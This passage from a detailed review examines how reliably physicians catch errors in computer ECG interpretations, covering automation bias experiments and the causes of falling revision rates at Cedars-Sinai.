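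That implies a correction rate of 92%, although the Swedish paper quotes 85% for the same study. Either figure could include errors that no physician noticed, because Bae and colleagues counted an error as corrected if the ordering physician fixed it or if the computer interpreted a repeat ECG correctly. The 217 errors are also counted by ECG rather than by patient, and all 1,057 ECGs came from only 409 people, so one alert physician could have corrected several errors.

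| Study | Who was expected to correct the error | Errors in the denominator | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Ordering physician | 382 patients with false atrial fibrillation | 76% |
| Anh and colleagues | Cardiologist reading first, or another physician | Incorrect computer readings | 94% for cardiologists reading first, 71% for other physicians |
| Smith and colleagues | Over-reading physician | About 99 ECGs with a wrong reading for atrial fibrillation | 62% |
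| Swedish primary care study | Treating primary care physician | 77 patients with false atrial fibrillation or flutter and a recorded reading | 53% |
| Bae and colleagues | Ordering physician, or the computer on a repeat ECG | 217 ECGs with false or missed atrial fibrillation | 92% |

The 62% found by Smith and colleagues is the only figure in the table for over-reading alone. The other four studies mostly measure what treating physicians do, so averaging all five would not improve the estimate.

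### What happened to the patients

In Sweden, physicians accepted the computer's false diagnosis in 36 patients, and a third of them (12) began anticoagulants because of it. In Michigan, 42% of the patients whose physician accepted the error received some inappropriate treatment. Accepted errors therefore often changed patients' care, although the patients affected were a small share of all those the computer misdiagnosed.

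None of the 12 Swedish patients had a major bleed, but the group was too small for this to be very reassuring. The paper gives the usual rate as 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients treated for a year. At that rate, 12 patients treated for a full year would have, on average, about half a bleed at most, so none is the most likely result even if the drugs were as dangerous for them as for anyone else. Bae and colleagues also reported inappropriate tests or treatment without serious consequences, again in a small group.

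A late correction can still help these patients, who may otherwise take an anticoagulant for years. Five of the 12 received the right diagnosis at a follow-up visit or from the regional anticoagulation service. The Swedish researchers proposed that the service's physicians, who are highly skilled in ECGs, over-read the tracing of everyone referred for treatment. They would read far fewer ECGs than a hospital's confirming physicians, and would check each one specifically to see whether the patient really has atrial fibrillation.

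### Findings that the computer leaves out

A false statement of atrial fibrillation gives the physician something specific to check, but when the computer misses a finding, the physician has to search the tracing for it unprompted. Four of the five studies in the table cover false diagnoses mainly or entirely, or do not report a separate catch rate for omissions. The fifth, by Bae and colleagues, includes 119 missed cases, but it combines the uncorrected ones with the uncorrected false diagnoses. We therefore can't determine from the five studies' catch rates how often physicians add findings the computer missed.

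Failing to report atrial fibrillation can be dangerous. A pacemaker makes the heartbeat regular, which hides the irregularity that usually reveals this rhythm. *Computer often fails to diagnose atrial fibrillation in ventricular paced rhythm*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes an elderly patient with a pacemaker who had a massive stroke. On one earlier ECG, the computer and the over-reading physician both reported a pacemaker in the upper chambers, although the tracing showed no pulses from one. On another, both noted the paced ventricles and the poor recording but gave no rhythm for the upper chambers. The blog's author thinks that both tracings showed atrial fibrillation and that the untreated rhythm caused the stroke.

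That judgment benefits from hindsight, but this type of omission is common. In the New York study by Poon and colleagues, the program failed to report the underlying rhythm on 138 of 343 tracings with pacemaker activity. The cardiologists who revised those reports were looking for rhythm errors, but a physician with many tracings left to review may stop reading once the pacemaker seems to be working.

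### Missed heart attacks

Recent studies of computer errors have concentrated on heart attacks in which the computer reports a normal ECG. These errors are harder to catch than false atrial fibrillation because the signs may be a slightly raised ST segment or a T wave too broad for its lead, and the reader may need an older ECG to recognize the change. They are also rare. About one in five of the computer's atrial fibrillation statements in Michigan was wrong, so a physician there had good reason to doubt them, but none of the 2,275 patients in *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG* had a final diagnosis of a heart attack. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is this rare, as Evans and colleagues found with planted breast cancers.

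Researchers who study these errors therefore usually begin with patients who turned out to have a blocked artery. McLaren (2023), in *Four patients with chest pain and 'normal' ECG*, summarizes a study he and his colleagues did of emergency patients for whom physicians had called a "Code STEMI", the alert that summons the catheterization team. The study covered two urban academic emergency departments from 2016 to 2022, according to Kusterbeck's *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion*. Of 394 patients whose blocked or narrowed artery needed treatment, 16 (4.1%) had a first ECG that the computer labeled normal or otherwise normal.

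Emergency physicians recognized the problem on six of those 16 ECGs in real time (37.5%). These patients reached the catheterization laboratory after 80 minutes on average, compared with 238 minutes for the others. With only 16 patients, the catch rate has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. It is also probably too high, because the study included only patients for whom someone eventually called the alert. It left out those whom physicians admitted with a less urgent diagnosis, and McLaren expects the computer to miss subtle changes more often in that group.

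The 37.5% figure is for emergency physicians, but the individual cases show what confirming cardiologists did with the same tracings. One patient had a completely blocked artery at the front of the heart. The computer called two successive ECGs normal, and the cardiologist who over-read them changed neither label. In another patient, the emergency physician immediately spotted a blockage on the side of the heart, while the cardiologist rated both ECGs "otherwise normal". In a third, the cardiologist changed "normal" to "inferior injury". McLaren chose these cases to illustrate a danger, so they show that cardiologists sometimes leave such errors uncorrected, but not how often.

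A case in McLaren (2025), *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG. Wait for troponin?*, shows how a physician can correct a report without catching the important error. A 50-year-old came to an emergency department after an hour of chest pain, and the computer called the ECG normal. The confirming cardiologist changed this to a nonspecific abnormality of the ST segment and T wave. The emergency physician had already seen signs of a blocked artery and sent the patient for catheterization, which found a 99% blockage. The cardiologist's edit would count as a revision, and it would also count as a caught error if any change from "normal" qualified.

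The emergency physician knew about the chest pain, which may have mattered more than extra time. In a comment on McLaren's four cases from 2023, the ECG teacher Ken Grauer reports needing less than five seconds per tracing to see that each patient needed prompt catheterization. Grauer knew that all four had chest pain and was reading an article about misleading normal ECGs, so the test was not blind. But it supports the claim that an expert can catch even a subtle error in the roughly six seconds that Zuckerman and colleagues observed, at least when the expert knows what to look for.

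### Whether a cardiologist's reading can settle the matter

In the study of 2,275 normal or otherwise normal ECGs, cardiologists agreed with the computer on 96.7%, and the researchers counted these as accurate, including any error that a cardiologist had accepted. They also checked the patients' discharge diagnoses, which is better evidence. But 98.6% of the patients went home from the emergency department and nobody followed them up, so the researchers would have missed a heart attack that another hospital diagnosed the next day.

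A Canadian study, *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (2024), also concluded that a normal computer reading is very accurate. McLaren objects to how it handled the case of a 68-year-old woman whose final diagnosis was a STEMI. The emergency physician had described raised ST segments in several leads, but the cardiologist who read the ECG for the study called it normal. The researchers considered the final diagnosis contentious because the first ECG didn't meet the formal criteria for a STEMI. McLaren argues that the standard should be the patient's outcome rather than the cardiologist's reading.

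McLaren is right that the state of the artery matters more than the cardiologist's opinion when deciding whether a normal label is safe. But it would be unfair to judge confirming physicians by the outcome alone, because some blocked arteries leave no visible sign on the ECG. A fair catch rate would count only cases where the blockage was proven and experts who didn't know the outcome agreed that the ECG showed it.

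Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025) partly answer this question in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*. They studied 42 patients with a proven heart attack from a blocked artery and at least one ECG that a conventional program had called normal. Using only the tracing, an AI program recognized the heart attack on the first ECG in 34 of them (81%), so it is hard to argue that the signs were invisible. Four of the tracings that the conventional program had called normal met the formal STEMI criteria.

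However, the team included only cases in which Stephen Smith, the emergency physician behind the blog, had recognized the heart attack on the ECG. The 81% therefore applies only to errors that at least one expert could see. The study also had no comparison group of healthy patients to show how often the AI raised false alarms, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI. Karim and colleagues didn't report how many of the 42 errors the confirming physicians corrected, which they could have learned by comparing the signed reports with the computer's.

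Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the rarity of these errors and propose that physicians read only the ECGs that the device has classified as abnormal, according to *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*. This would save a great deal of time, but physicians would no longer check the reports in which a missed heart attack is hardest to notice.

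## Does seeing the computer's statement first change the physician's reading?

Even a physician who studies the tracing carefully may sign a wrong report, because the computer's interpretation is in view from the start and can affect what they look for and how they judge a doubtful wave. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The term comes from aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning.

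A reading is independent if the physician would have reached it whatever the computer had printed. Effort doesn't guarantee this, because a physician can spend five minutes on a tracing and still agree with "inferior infarct" only because those words made a small dip in the wave look important.

It is hard to tell from watching physicians whether the computer's statement changes their reading, as an experiment by Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) shows. In *Tell Me or Show Me*, they tracked the eyes of physicians at University Hospital Würzburg in Germany as they diagnosed nine ECGs. Three ECGs came with a written diagnosis, three had the relevant parts of the tracing marked, and three came with no help. The written diagnosis raised the physicians' accuracy from 56% to 80%, but they spent almost the same share of their viewing time on the relevant parts of the tracing, 31% without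 it and 32% with it. Marking those parts raised the share to 50% but accuracy only to 66%, an increase that could be due to chance.

The written diagnosis changed the physicians' answers without drawing their eyes to the evidence. Eye tracking can therefore show that a physician looked at the waves, but not that the physician based the diagnosis on them. The experiment included only 23 physicians, with usable eye-tracking data from 18. The written diagnosis was always correct, so the experiment can't show how physicians respond when it is wrong.

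### How much correct text helps

In *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation*, Milliken, Pipberger and colleagues (1983) tested the US Veterans Administration's ECG program with nine experienced readers. The readers interpreted ECGs from 180 patients, first without the computer's report and then with it. The researchers knew each patient's true diagnosis from evidence other than the ECG. On average, the readers were right 54% of the time before they saw the report and 62% afterwards. The computer alone was right 76% of the time.

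The readers would have scored 76% if they had copied the computer. Their scores rose only about a third of the way to that figure, so these experts kept many of their own mistakes when better advice was available. The averages also don't show how often a reader replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one from the computer.

Junior doctors can also fail to use good advice from the computer. Goodacre and colleagues (2001), in *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation*, gave ten junior emergency doctors 50 ECGs each, half of them with the computer's report. The doctors made major errors on 18.4% of the ECGs with a report and 22.4% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The computer made major errors on only two of the 50 ECGs (4%), so doctors who saw its report made more than four times as many major errors as they would have made by copying it.

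Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, found a clearer benefit. They gave 40 primary care physicians around Minneapolis and St. Paul ten written cases based on real visits. A random half also received the computer's reports. These physicians agreed more often with the patients' actual diagnoses, especially in two cases where the diagnosis was uncommon and the report mentioned it. They also spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG, which implies about 45 seconds instead of a minute.

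The computer's statement is probably most useful when it reminds a physician of an uncommon diagnosis, because the physician may then recognize a pattern that would not otherwise have come to mind. But the physicians studied were also more likely to make a wrong diagnosis when the computer's report gave it.

The computer's text can therefore raise physicians' average accuracy even if it lowers their accuracy on every wrong report. Suppose correct text raises accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong text lowers it by 30. If 10% of reports are wrong, average accuracy rises by 10.5 points (0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 30). The text would help on average until a third of the reports were wrong. The average that Brailer and colleagues reported for their cardiologists could include a similar loss on wrong reports.

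### What happens when the text is wrong

Researchers can separate the two effects by deliberately showing physicians incorrect computer statements. Tsai and colleagues (2003) had 30 residents read 23 ECGs with or without a computer diagnosis. The computer diagnoses generally improved the residents' accuracy, but incorrect ones significantly influenced their readings.

A larger experiment in the Czech Republic resembles over-reading more closely. For *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation* (2017), Novotny, Bond and colleagues recruited 30 junior physicians at University Hospital Brno, 15 in cardiology and 15 in other branches of internal medicine. Each physician read the same 100 tracings three times, four weeks apart. In one round the tracings came without a proposed diagnosis. In another, each came with a single proposal, and half of the proposals were deliberately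 wrong. The physician had to either confirm the proposal or reject it and write another diagnosis, with no time limit.

| Response to a single proposal | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct proposal | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Accepted a wrong proposal | 30.7% | 42.3% |

The cardiology fellows thus rejected about 69% of the wrong proposals and the others about 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures are upper limits on their catch rates, because a physician could replace one wrong diagnosis with another. Both groups also rejected more than a tenth of the correct proposals.

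Some of the physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake without it, so their accuracy has to be compared with that of unaided readings. By that comparison, seeing a wrong diagnosis substantially reduced accuracy in both groups. Since nobody was hurrying the fellows, lack of time can't explain the loss.

Even so, accuracy was higher on average with a single proposal than with none, although half of the proposals were wrong. Correct proposals must therefore have raised accuracy more than wrong ones lowered it. *Automation bias in medicine* (Bond and colleagues, 2018) reports that wrong proposals reduced accuracy by 43.2% for cardiology fellows and 58.95% for the others. The paper appears to reanalyse the same 9,000 readings rather than report a second experiment.

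Wrong computer statements can also make physicians who reject them less confident. When the cardiology fellows in Brno reached the right diagnosis despite a wrong proposal, they rated their confidence at an average of 7.76 out of 10, compared with 8.40 when the proposal was correct. A British clinician described this kind of doubt in *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024), an interview study of 23 clinicians. The machine had printed "STEMI" at the top of an ECG, but "for the life of me, I could not see the STEMI". A less confident physician might leave "possible" before the diagnosis instead of deleting it.

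### When the reading stays the same but the treatment changes

The computer's text can influence a physician without changing how they read the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), Southern and Arnsten described a patient to 105 residents at teaching conferences and asked them to interpret the patient's ECG and choose a treatment. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a false computer statement of acute ischemia, and the others had no computer interpretation.

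The false statement did not significantly change how the residents read the ECG. But 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization (reopening or bypassing a blocked artery), compared with 10% of those who didn't. Among the residents who thought the ECG showed ischemia, the figures were 54% and 25%. The words "acute ischemia" may have made residents more confident in a suspicion they already had, or more worried about ignoring a warning.

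All the residents saw the same ECG, so another tracing might have produced a smaller effect or none. Still, the result matters for over-reading because the ordering physician may act on a false statement before the confirming physician deletes it. Comparing the computer's text with the signed text would count that deletion as a success even if the ordering physician had already acted on the statement.

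### Whether experience protects cardiologists

The physicians in Brno were in their third year of training on average, and the others who received deliberately wrong ECG text were mostly residents or primary care physicians. Most confirming physicians have read far more tracings. They may also know which of their program's statements are most often wrong, and discount those.

The experienced readers in the Veterans Administration study took only part of the computer's good advice. Cardiologists were similarly reluctant in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), in which five of them looked for severe narrowing of a heart valve on ultrasound, with and without AI guidance. None consistently accepted the AI's recommendation. Those who accepted it more tended to improve more, but only two improved significantly.

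Experts who are reluctant to follow a machine don't necessarily reject its wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that suggestions came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

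Experience more than doubled the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced still misread over half of those mammograms. ECGs may differ, since a clear P wave before every beat contradicts "atrial fibrillation" more plainly than most shadows on a mammogram contradict a cancer grade. The mammography result is more worrying for subtle ST segment changes, where a wrong computer statement may be harder to spot.

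Anh and colleagues found that cardiologists did worse when over-reading than when reading first, which would fit automation bias. But the computer's text may have been on the page in both roles, so their result can't separate the effect of that text from the effects of the patient's history or a long worklist.

### Reading the tracing before the text

A physician could try to stay independent by covering the computer's text until after reading the waves. Several of the British clinicians said they had been taught to ignore the text, and a few used it mainly to compare with their own findings. The habits they described may differ from what they do on a busy day, and some may never over-read ECGs for other physicians' patients.

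Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of order directly in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*. They asked 25 residents and 19 specialists at the University Hospital of Siena, Italy, to read 20 difficult ECGs with short case descriptions. A simulated AI gave the right diagnosis on 70% of the tracings. The team randomly assigned 21 readers to write a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and 23 to see the AI's diagnosis with the tracing.

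| Readers | Own diagnosis, no help | Own diagnosis first, then AI | AI's diagnosis shown with the tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| Specialists | 66% | 68% | 82% |

Specialists who wrote a diagnosis before seeing the AI's gained almost nothing from its advice, although it was right slightly more often than they were. Writing first protected their independence, but it also meant they missed useful help. Readers who saw the AI's diagnosis immediately did much better, which surprised the researchers.

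These readers can't simply have copied the AI, because copying would have given them 70% accuracy. Even if the residents had accepted every correct diagnosis, they would have needed another 13 percentage points to reach their score, all from the 30% of cases the AI got wrong. They must have been right on at least four in ten of those cases, and by the same calculation so must the specialists. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that seeing another interpretation prompts people to reflect, especially if they feel solely responsible for the decision.

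That is encouraging for over-reading, but the groups were small and made up of different people, so differences in skill could explain part of the gap. The AI's first five diagnoses were also always correct, which gave readers a reason to trust it.

Reading the test before seeing the computer's advice doesn't always prevent errors either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment in which wrong advice swayed radiologists in 36.1% of cases when it came before their own reading and 33.9% when it came after.

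A hospital could keep the physician's reading independent and still use the computer. In *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues studied an arrangement in which the first reader never sees the AI's answer. If the two disagree, a second physician reads the case without knowing about the disagreement, and the majority decides. This worked best for knee scans, X-rays and endoscopy. For ECGs, showing the AI's advice beside the tracing worked best, at 82%. That figure matches the one from the Siena experiment and probably comes from the same data.

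The Brno team tried another remedy, a list of four possible diagnoses for each tracing. Their fellows did better with the list than with no proposal, and Novotny and colleagues think that several options make readers reason more deliberately. But the list always included the right diagnosis, so even a random guess would be correct a quarter of the time. A real program's list might not include it. The fellows had also read the same tracings twice before.

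### Newer AI programs

More accurate programs make an average benefit easier to show, but recent ECG studies often don't report what happens when the program is wrong. *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) tested MyoECG, an AI program that looks for cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle). Six physicians read 403 ECGs, 260 of them from patients with the disease. Without help, they were right 64.6% of the time on average, compared with 82.9% for the program alone.

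The program's help raised the physicians' average accuracy. They correctly identified a larger share of patients and correctly cleared a larger share of healthy people. After accounting for differences between readers and between cases, accuracy at naming the type of cardiomyopathy rose by 13.5 percentage points, but the margin of error ranged from a small loss to a gain of 28.6 points.

The study gives no separate results for the ECGs that MyoECG got wrong. If physicians copied every answer, their average would rise to 82.9%, but they would also make more errors on the ECGs the program misread. To show whether physicians supervised the program, the researchers would have to report how often physicians kept a correct diagnosis when the program contradicted it.

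How a program presents its answer may also matter. Goutier, Dege and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Decision-Making through Human-AI Collaboration*, tested several ways of presenting AI advice, including a pre-filled answer form much like the text box in a hospital's ECG software. People gave more correct answers when the researchers used the more forceful presentations for tracings on which they expected the AI to do better than a person (52.4%) than when they assigned the presentations at random (43.5%). But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pre-filled form. We can also learn little about cardiologists from the results, because the 58 participants were mostly paramedics and people outside the medical professions, and they read only one lead.

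### Error-rich tests and the daily queue

The experiments differ widely in how often the computer was wrong.

| Study | Share of computer answers that were wrong | Readers' accuracy without and with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Milliken and colleagues | 24% | 54% and 62% |
| *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation* | 4%, counting major errors | 77.6% and 81.6% free of major errors |
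| Novotny and colleagues | 50% | Higher on average with text, but lower when it was wrong |
| *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* | 30% | 45% and 83% for residents, 66% and 82% for specialists, with the AI shown first |
| Grundgeiger and colleagues | None | 56% and 80% |

Novotny and colleagues acknowledge that a 50% error rate doesn't necessarily reflect real ECG programs. Mayo Clinic specialists rejected only 13.5% of the 12SL program's reports. The fellows in Brno received no feedback during the experiment, but anyone who noticed a few obvious mistakes had good reason to doubt the next proposal, much more than a physician whose program has been right 30 times in a row.

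The commentary *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong* argues that more accurate systems may increase automation bias, because people rely more on a program that seems reliable. Evans and colleagues' study with planted mammograms supports this indirectly, since radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. On this reasoning, the fellows, who rejected 58% to 69% of wrong proposals, would reject a smaller share in a daily queue.

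Other differences point the opposite way. The fellows had no patient histories, older tracings or printed measurements, which confirming cardiologists usually have, along with much more practice. The researchers also chose the incorrect diagnoses themselves, and these may have been harder or easier to reject than a program's real mistakes.

In Smith and colleagues' study, physicians doing routine over-reading corrected 62% of one program's errors about atrial fibrillation, a rate between those of the two groups in Brno. The readers and the errors were so different that the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that accepting about a third of wrong statements isn't limited to the laboratory. An experiment can attribute part of that acceptance to the computer's statement by comparing readings made with and without it, while the routine figure could also reflect difficult tracings or physicians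 who didn't look at them.

An experiment could settle much of this by using experienced confirming physicians, their own hospital's software and a low error rate. The physicians would have to read some tracings that the computer got wrong with its statement visible, and similar tracings without it. If only 5% of reports contained errors, each physician would need to read 1,000 tracings to encounter 50 errors, which helps explain why researchers prefer sets with a higher proportion of errors.

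### Confirmed reports as a standard of truth

Researchers who test an ECG program often use the confirmed report as the correct answer, because hospitals already have many of these reports. But if the physician could see the computer's text while writing the report, the report may agree with the program because the text influenced the physician.

The Brno results show how much this weakens the evidence. Cardiology fellows were about three times as likely to accept a correct proposal as a wrong one (89.6% against 30.7%). If 10% of a program's statements were wrong and physicians accepted statements at these rates, 3.7% of the accepted statements would be wrong. At the other fellows' rates, the figure would be 5.1%.

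By comparison, a physician who reads without seeing the computer's statement might name the correct diagnosis on only 70% of tracings and happen to make the same mistake as the computer on 5% of the tracings the computer gets wrong. When this physician and the computer agree, they would be wrong only 0.8% of the time. The unaided physician is less accurate than the fellows who saw a correct proposal, but agreement is stronger evidence that the diagnosis is correct because the two readings were separate.

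A report written with the computer's help can therefore be better for the patient but a worse standard for judging the computer. In Smith and colleagues' study, experts found the Veritas program right about atrial fibrillation on 80.2% of 500 selected ECGs. If the researchers had used the signed reports as the standard, Veritas would have scored about 85%, because physicians changed its reading on only about 73 of the 500. The errors they accepted would have counted as correct.

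The problem is worse when researchers compare two programs. Suppose both are wrong about atrial fibrillation on 10% of ECGs, but make their mistakes independently. Physicians see only the first program's text, correct 60% of its errors and change nothing else. The first program's error rate, measured against the signed reports, is then 6%. The second program's is 13.2%, because it is also marked wrong whenever it correctly contradicts an error that a physician accepted. A hospital might then reject an equally good program because the signed reports contain its old program's uncorrected errors.

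NewYork-Presbyterian calls the cardiologists' consensus in Poon and colleagues' study the "gold standard", but the second cardiologist never saw the computer errors that the first had accepted. To find out how many such errors there were, a second reader could interpret a random sample of the ECGs on which the first cardiologist and the computer agreed, without seeing the computer's text.

Evidence from outside the ECG avoids the problem, as it did for the 180 patients in the Veterans Administration study, but it is less often available for rhythms. For rhythms, researchers need cardiologists to read the tracing before they see the computer's statement.

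## Why physicians now change fewer reports

Physicians at Cedars-Sinai changed 42.2% of computer reports in 2011–12 and 18.4% in 2023. This decline could have occurred because a better ECG program left fewer errors to correct or because physicians checked less closely. Chiu and colleagues compared the computer's text with the signed text and suggest that better software may be the reason, but they acknowledge that they couldn't account for physicians joining or leaving, or for changes in the hospital's practices.

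The next table sets their revision rates beside the versions of GE's 12SL program that wrote the reports.

| Period | ECGs in the sample | Revision rate | Version 21 or older | Version 22 | Version 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| 2015–16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| 2017–18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 28% | 72% | 0% |
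| 2019–20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 21% | 65% | 14% |
| 2021–22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | 0% | 2% | 98% |

The revision rate peaked in 2015–16, just as version 22 replaced most of the older software, and then more than halved by 2019–20. If version 22 had been a clear improvement, physicians should have changed fewer reports as it spread. In 2017–18 the older versions' share rose again, yet the revision rate fell by eight percentage points.

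Besides better software, at least four other changes could lower the rate:

- different physicians, with different editing habits, read the ECGs;
- physicians stop making certain changes of wording, or get new editing tools;
- the tracings become easier;
- physicians check the reports less closely.

Several of these could have happened at once.

### One program version with two revision rates

Chiu and colleagues found higher revision rates for older versions of the program. But the hospital used the older versions mainly in the earlier years, so that comparison can't separate the effect of the software from everything else that changed. A better test is to follow a single version over time. Version 22 produced most of the reports in both 2015–16 and 2019–20. Chiu and colleagues don't give its revision rate for each period, but their totals limit what it could have been.

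In 2015–16, physicians changed 47.57% of 9,600 reports, or 4,567. Other versions wrote 1,111 of the 9,600. Suppose physicians changed every one of those, which leaves as few changes as possible for the 8,489 reports by version 22:

(4,567 − 1,111) / 8,489 = 40.7%

In 2019–20, physicians changed 21.72% of 11,973 reports, or 2,601. Suppose this time that every change was to one of the 7,784 reports by version 22:

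2,601 / 7,784 = 33.4%

Version 22's revision rate was therefore at least 40.7% in the first period and at most 33.4% in the second. The real fall was probably much larger than seven percentage points, since both assumptions are extreme. If physicians revised reports from all versions at the same rate within each period, the rate fell from about 48% to 22%.

Version 23 can't have contributed much to the decline between 2015–16 and 2019–20. In 2015–16, when the sample contained no version 23 reports, physicians changed 47.6% of reports. In 2019–20, even if they left all 1,722 version 23 reports unchanged, they would have changed only 25.4% of the other 10,251.

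New software versions therefore can't explain the whole decline. This conclusion comes from a calculation using the table in Chiu and colleagues' paper, not from a result they reported. It doesn't show that physicians scrutinized reports less, because the software's settings could have changed while the version stayed the same. The contents of GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician’s Guide* (2019) list "screening criteria" that suppress some statements to reduce false alarms. The guide covers only version 23, but if Cedars-Sinai began to use similar criteria with version 22, the software would have printed fewer doubtful statements for physicians to delete.

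Software is a more plausible explanation for the last drop, from 25.6% in 2021–22 to 18.4% in 2023, when version 23 almost completely replaced the other versions. If physicians changed 18.4% of version 23's reports in both periods, they must have changed about 33% of the other versions' reports in 2021–22. That is possible, but 33% is close to the highest rate version 22 could have had in 2019–20. Its rate could have been that high then only if physicians left almost all the other versions' reports unchanged. Otherwise, version 22's rate must have gone up again later.

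GE's list of software improvements also gives only modest support to the software explanation. The improvements listed since 2010 include better detection of pacemaker pulses, new criteria for a thickened left ventricle, and recognition of the Brugada pattern, a rare sign that a patient is at risk of dangerous heart rhythms. At Cedars-Sinai, terms for pacemakers and for enlarged or thickened chambers made up only an eighth of all the diagnostic terms that physicians added or deleted, so most of the edits would still have been needed even if the software had handled both subjects perfectly. The list probably leaves out many smaller changes, however.

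### Different readers, wording and tracings

Sample sizes suggest that the mix of physicians changed a great deal between periods. Cedars-Sinai recorded about 59,000 ECGs a year on average. If that number was steady, the sample contains about 8% of the ECGs from 2015–16 but 70% of those from 2023. Chiu and colleagues capped the number of reports only for the eight busiest readers, so these eight probably did most of the reading in the periods with small samples. The study's exclusions may also have removed more reports in some years than in others.

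The share of reports changed can fall steeply when different physicians read the ECGs, even if nobody's habits change. Suppose one physician always changes 60% of reports and another always changes 10%. If the first physician's share of the ECGs falls from three quarters to one quarter, the overall rate falls from 47.5% to 22.5%. These figures are invented, but the overall rates are close to the real ones for 2015–16 and 2019–20.

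The share of reports that physicians changed at Cedars-Sinai fell by 26 percentage points between 2015–16 and 2019–20. The differences between experience groups are smaller than that. Moving all the work from physicians with 16 to 23 years of experience to those with less than 15 would lower the share by 17 points. But individual physicians can differ much more than group averages do.

New editing tools are a less likely cause, because physicians at Cedars-Sinai entered all their corrections as free text. A change in which edits they chose to make could matter more. By the rough estimate given earlier, about half of the changed reports kept the same diagnostic terms. If physicians had stopped making edits such as deleting "Normal" from "Normal sinus rhythm", the revision rate could have fallen by many percentage points without any drop in diagnostic corrections. Chiu and colleagues could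 check this by counting the changes to diagnostic terms separately for each period. If those changes held steady while the overall rate fell, the decline would mostly reflect fewer edits to style.

Judging by the published figures, easier tracings explain little of the drop in revisions. Revision rates in intensive care and on general wards were nearly the same. By the paper's counts, physicians changed about 32.0% of reports on ECGs recorded outside regular hours and 30.4% of the rest, and weekends and weekdays differed by a similarly small amount. Moving every ECG from one of these categories to the other would shift the rate by less than two points. The tracings could have become easier in ways that location and time of day don't capture. The period 2019–20 also includes the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals had an unusual mix of patients.

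The remaining explanation is that physicians scrutinize the reports less. With the same program and similar tracings, the computer's error rate should stay about the same, so physicians must be catching a smaller share of errors, making fewer unneeded edits, or both. If the program was wrong in 13.5% of reports, the share that specialists at the Mayo Clinic rejected, going from catching every error to catching none would lower the revision rate by 13.5 points, about half of the 26-point fall. At least 12 points would then have to come from fewer edits to reports that were already good enough. Under a broader definition of an error, missed corrections could account for the whole fall.

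The hospital could remove the effects of turnover and new software by following the same physicians and the same program version through both periods. Experts could then reread a random sample of the reports that those physicians left unchanged in each period. If a larger share of these reports were wrong in the later period, and the tracings were equally hard to read, the likely explanation would be that the physicians had reviewed them less carefully.

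### Whether ECG programs make fewer errors than before

A large fall in computer error rates elsewhere would make the software explanation more convincing. Researchers have counted these errors for decades, but their results don't show a simple trend.

Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989) tested a predecessor of the Cedars-Sinai program in *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians*. They used the Marquette MAC II, into which the manufacturer had built the 12SL program in 1982. Two primary care physicians and two ECG experts read 115 tracings from patients admitted to a family practice service in Gainesville, Florida, in early 1984. Both experts saw a probable or definite acute heart attack on eight tracings, but the program did not strongly indicate one on three of those eight. For a 53-year-old woman whose heart attack was still developing,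 it reported only a "non-specific" T wave abnormality and a long QT interval.

Eight heart attacks are too few to estimate an error rate, and Grauer and colleagues said they hadn't set out to measure accuracy. An overall error rate would also have depended on which expert's readings they treated as correct. The two experts agreed on every finding in only 25 of the 115 tracings (22%), although most of their disagreements had no clinical importance.

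A larger study of rhythm alone, *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm* (Shah and Rubin, 2007), compared computer readings of 2,112 randomly selected ECGs with those of two experts. The computer got the rhythm wrong on 254 (12%), close to the 13.2% of rhythm statements that cardiologists revised in the New York study of 2005. More than half of the 254 reports contained another major error.

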